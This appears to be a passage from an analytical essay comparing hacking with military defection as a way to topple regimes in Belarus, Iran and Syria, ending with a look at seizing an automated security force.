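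Lukashenko won a seventh term in January 2025, in an election the opposition called a farce. In July 2026 the rights group Viasna counted 864 political prisoners. He had released hundreds since Donald Trump's return to the White House, including 250 in one deal in March 2026, when the United States lifted sanctions on two state banks and the finance ministry and agreed to do the same for major potash producers. RFE/RL's *Belarus Releases 25 Prisoners After Lukashenko's Latest Talks With US Envoy Coale* reports that another 25 left prison after talks that September, in exchange for relief for two companies. The railway hackers had asked for the release of 50 prisoners and got none. A government can often recover from a cyberattack by restoring backups or replacing equipment, but Lukashenko needed Washington's agreement to get the sanctions relief he wanted.

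### Iran after the death of its ruler

Iran had both a mass uprising and a devastating foreign attack within two months. In January 2026 millions of people protested in all 31 provinces, the largest protests since the 1979 revolution. Anastasopoulos and Lian write that the government survived through extreme violence, using live ammunition and foreign Shia militias, and that more than 30,000 people may have died. That figure is hard to verify, partly because the authorities had cut off the internet.

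Iran's crackdown depended on people who were willing to shoot. Automated force is supposed to remove the risk that troops will refuse to fire on a crowd. Foreign fighters are an older way to reduce that risk, because they have fewer friends and relatives among the protesters. Iran's rulers may have used them because they doubted some of their own forces, but they could equally have wanted more men.

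On 28 February, an air strike killed Ali Khamenei and about 40 other senior officials, more of the leadership than most coups remove. Israel had used hacked cameras to help prepare the strike. Eight days later, the Assembly of Experts, a body of 88 clerics, chose Khamenei's son Mojtaba as his successor, according to CBS News' *Iran names new supreme leader, Mojtaba Khamenei, Iranian state media reports*. CNN's *Iran names slain supreme leader's son as successor, in a defiant message* (2026) reports that the president, parliament and Revolutionary Guards then publicly pledged allegiance to him.

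Such pledges are weak evidence of what people privately believed, especially during a war. They mattered because other officials could see them. Anyone waiting for a major institution to break with the regime saw every one of them support it.

Mojtaba Khamenei's own position as the new leader was much less clear. *How the absence of Iran's new supreme leader is becoming a liability* (Hafezi and McDowall, 2026) reported that he neither attended the main funeral ceremonies for his father in July nor sent a written message. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Iran's New Leaders Post-Ali Khamenei* (2026) reported that month that a group of military, clerical and civilian figures had been making decisions since the killing. State media had so little footage of Mojtaba that they used AI-generated video.

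He had still not appeared in public near the end of the year, according to ABP Live's *Who Controls Iran After Khamenei?*. On 26 November he issued a written message calling on the Basij militia to expand its reach across society. President Masoud Pezeshkian said in August that communicating with him was "very difficult at the moment", then said in September that they had met twice, once for more than seven hours. Reuters had reported in April that Guards commanders had a dominant role in decisions.

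The strike removed the ruler, as a coup would have, but appears to have moved power within the Islamic Republic toward the Revolutionary Guards, the organization best equipped to put down another uprising. Iran's constitutional procedure for choosing a successor helped the regime, and a dictatorship built around one man might lack such a procedure.

The outcome doesn't rule out that a technical attack combined with an uprising could bring down the Iranian government. The strike came weeks after the government had crushed the January protests, when survivors were mourning or in prison and bombs were falling on their cities. If hackers had disabled the security forces' communications in the first days of January, more units might have hesitated, but they might also have fired sooner because they could not call for help.

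### Syria's army and the spyware on its phones

Of the three countries, only Syria saw its government fall. Rebels led by the Islamist group Hayat Tahrir al-Sham attacked on 27 November 2024, took Aleppo within days and reached Damascus on 8 December. Farhan al-Khouli, a 23-year-old conscript, was at an outpost near Idlib that should have had nine soldiers but had three. When an officer phoned to tell him to fight an approaching convoy, he put the phone on airplane mode, changed into civilian clothes and walked away. "When they saw one person flee, everyone started to toss their weapons and run," he said in Reuters' *How Assad's army collapsed in Syria*. A threshold model predicts that defection will spread in much this way.

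Khouli earned about $40 a month. Other soldiers had paid their officers to let them go home, and some officers pocketed the salaries of absent men. Much of the army's command had depended on Iranian advisers and the Lebanese militia Hezbollah, most of whom had left by then. A colonel in Hama told The Telegraph that his unit officially had 2,500 rifles and 50 armored vehicles, but actually had fewer than 200 rifles, most of them broken, and no working vehicles (*The implosion of Assad’s army, told by those who dropped their weapons*).

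Poor pay and equipment don't fully explain why the best units failed to defend Damascus. In *Anatomy of a Military Fall*, Sayigh (2024) thinks senior commanders may have given up once they sensed that Assad could no longer bring in foreign soldiers or money. Assad had also let living standards collapse among the Alawites, the minority to which he and much of his army belonged. In Egypt in 2011, generals eased out a president and kept power for themselves. Sayigh thinks Syria's commanders stood aside because they lacked the political independence to do the same.

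The spyware had appeared several months earlier, in early summer 2024, when a phone app began circulating among officers through a Telegram channel. It was presented as coming from the Syria Trust for Development, a charity that Assad's wife oversaw, and offered payments of about $40 a month. New Lines Magazine's *How a Spyware App Compromised Assad’s Army* reports that a questionnaire asked for each officer's rank and exact posting, down to the battalion. The app also installed SpyMax, a commercial surveillance program that could reveal a phone's location, record calls, copy files and switch on the camera. The magazine estimates that the app infected thousands of phones, based partly on the channel's mention of 1,500 payments in one month. Nobody has established who ran the app.

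Such data would have helped an attacker. A list of battalion commanders and their locations could have shown which parts of the front had too few troops, and recorded calls could have revealed the commanders' plans. New Lines Magazine also suggests that intruders may have sent false orders. On 6 December, troops loyal to two generals fought each other near Hama for more than two hours after one had ordered a withdrawal and the other an advance.

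Soldiers elsewhere heard voices on their walkie-talkies telling them to drop their weapons and leave. A lieutenant in Latakia did not recognize the speaker and assumed he was a rebel. But the app infected Android phones, and someone with a captured radio could have sent these messages without it. The speakers could also have been Syrian officers who had given up. Generals can issue conflicting orders without any hacking, particularly when the central command has stopped working.

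Even if the orders were false, soldiers were ready to believe them. A sergeant near Aleppo recalled that his unit "didn't have to be told twice". A false order to go home works best on soldiers who already want to leave, and it gives them an excuse if the regime survives. The same order might have failed in an army that was well paid and trusted its generals.

The spyware may therefore have sped up the rebel advance, but there is no proof that the rebels ever received its data. Israel or another foreign service could have been the operator. The hypothesis is also hard to test because officers poor enough to install an app in return for $40 had a strong reason to desert anyway. Researchers would have to compare units with similar pay, supplies and distance from the front to see whether those with more infected phones collapsed sooner or came under better-aimed attacks. The operator's server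 records, if they survive, could show who read the data and when.

Desertion removed Assad but did not determine what replaced him. Al-Sharaa, the rebels' leader, became president. ECFR's *Two years on* says his government has made more progress in stabilizing the country than seemed possible, but also that he and a small circle of former rebels have centralized power. A new parliament, which first met in July 2026, has little influence, and the plan for an election by 2030 appears to be off the agenda. In 2025, government-affiliated forces attacked Alawites and Druze.

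### Seizing a system that needs almost no people

In all three countries, rulers still depended on people to use force. The case for technical attack would be far stronger against a regime that had replaced nearly all its soldiers and police with machines. Whoever took over the machines' control system would immediately gain power that once required an army's defection, and the old ruler would have no loyal regiments to fall back on.

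Several things would have to be true for this to work:

- The machines can patrol, arrest, guard and kill without people, and can also get fuel, ammunition and repairs without people who might refuse to supply them.
- One control system commands enough of them to defeat the rest.
- The intruder can give orders that the machines accept, which is much harder than making them stop.
- The old rulers can't recover by cutting the power, disconnecting the machines or installing a clean copy of the software.
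- No foreign army or second intruder takes advantage of the confusion.

No government has built such a system, and a careful ruler could make one harder to seize by requiring several officials to approve each order. In a hypothetical case with invented figures, one secret key authorizes all orders, and an intruder has a 10 percent chance of stealing it in a given year. If five officials each hold a separate key, any three must approve an order, and each key carries the same independent risk, the chance that an intruder steals at least three falls to about 0.9 percent. But three officials could then block every order by refusing to approve it, so the ruler would again depend on people, though on five officials instead of an army.

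A successful intruder would probably be a security chief, a supplier or a foreign intelligence service, since they have the best access. None of them has much reason to give up control of the machines. Soldiers who refuse to fire on a crowd can refuse again under the next ruler, which gives the public some protection. Someone who takes power by capturing obedient machines owes nothing to soldiers or protesters, and people who dislike him have no more power over him than they had over the old ruler.

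Democratic dissidents might take control of the enforcement system first and keep their promise to hold elections. Armed seizures of power have sometimes led to democracy, as in Portugal, where junior officers overthrew the dictatorship in 1974 and voters elected an assembly a year later. But those officers commanded soldiers who could have turned against them, and huge crowds had come out in support. If force were automated, the public would depend much more on the goodwill of whoever had captured the system.

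The Cyber Partisans have already asked Belarusians for this kind of trust on a small scale. They promised to use the stolen data only against the regime's accomplices and to delete it after they won. CEPA points out that the hackers' professed ethics are the only safeguard. When DW asked why the group had so readily looked up a journalist's details, its representative said it had been a mistake.

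Dissidents who captured an automated army could reduce the danger by permanently disabling it instead of using it. Any future government would then have to recruit people, who could refuse its orders. But the country would be defenseless for some time, and a neighbor or an armed gang might take advantage. The captors would also find it easy to persuade themselves to keep the machines for just a few more months.

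### What hacks have done in place of defectors

Hackers have been most effective at exposing what a regime does. A defecting officer can describe the orders he received, but the Cyber Partisans published recordings of senior police discussing arrests. They could also expose thousands of officers at once, which no single defector could do. They still needed former officers to explain much of the material.

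Hacks can also disrupt a government's surveillance for a while or slow its response. During Operation Heatwave in Belarus, many Interior Ministry services stopped for about a week, and hackers and saboteurs together may have delayed Russian equipment for another week. A short delay can matter a great deal if a crowd is already outside the palace. Belarus had no such crowd, and the government had time to make repairs.

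No known hack has stopped police and soldiers across a whole country from carrying out orders. Attackers have to find a way into each system, and the police and soldiers can still use another radio, a paper list or their memory. Defectors are harder to work around because they take their skills with them and may persuade others to follow. Syria's Air Intelligence Directorate threatened to punish its men "without leniency" if they did not fight, but they kept deserting even though the threat had reached them.

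No hack has given a new government the acceptance it needs to rule, either. In Damascus, Assad's prime minister stayed behind and offered to work with whoever took over, which helped keep the ministries running. In Tehran, public pledges from clerics, politicians and commanders helped Mojtaba Khamenei gain acceptance, although almost nobody had seen him. The Cyber Partisans could not give a new government in Minsk that kind of backing, because they remain anonymous for their own safety. Their public spokeswoman told Gallagher that even she does not know who they are.
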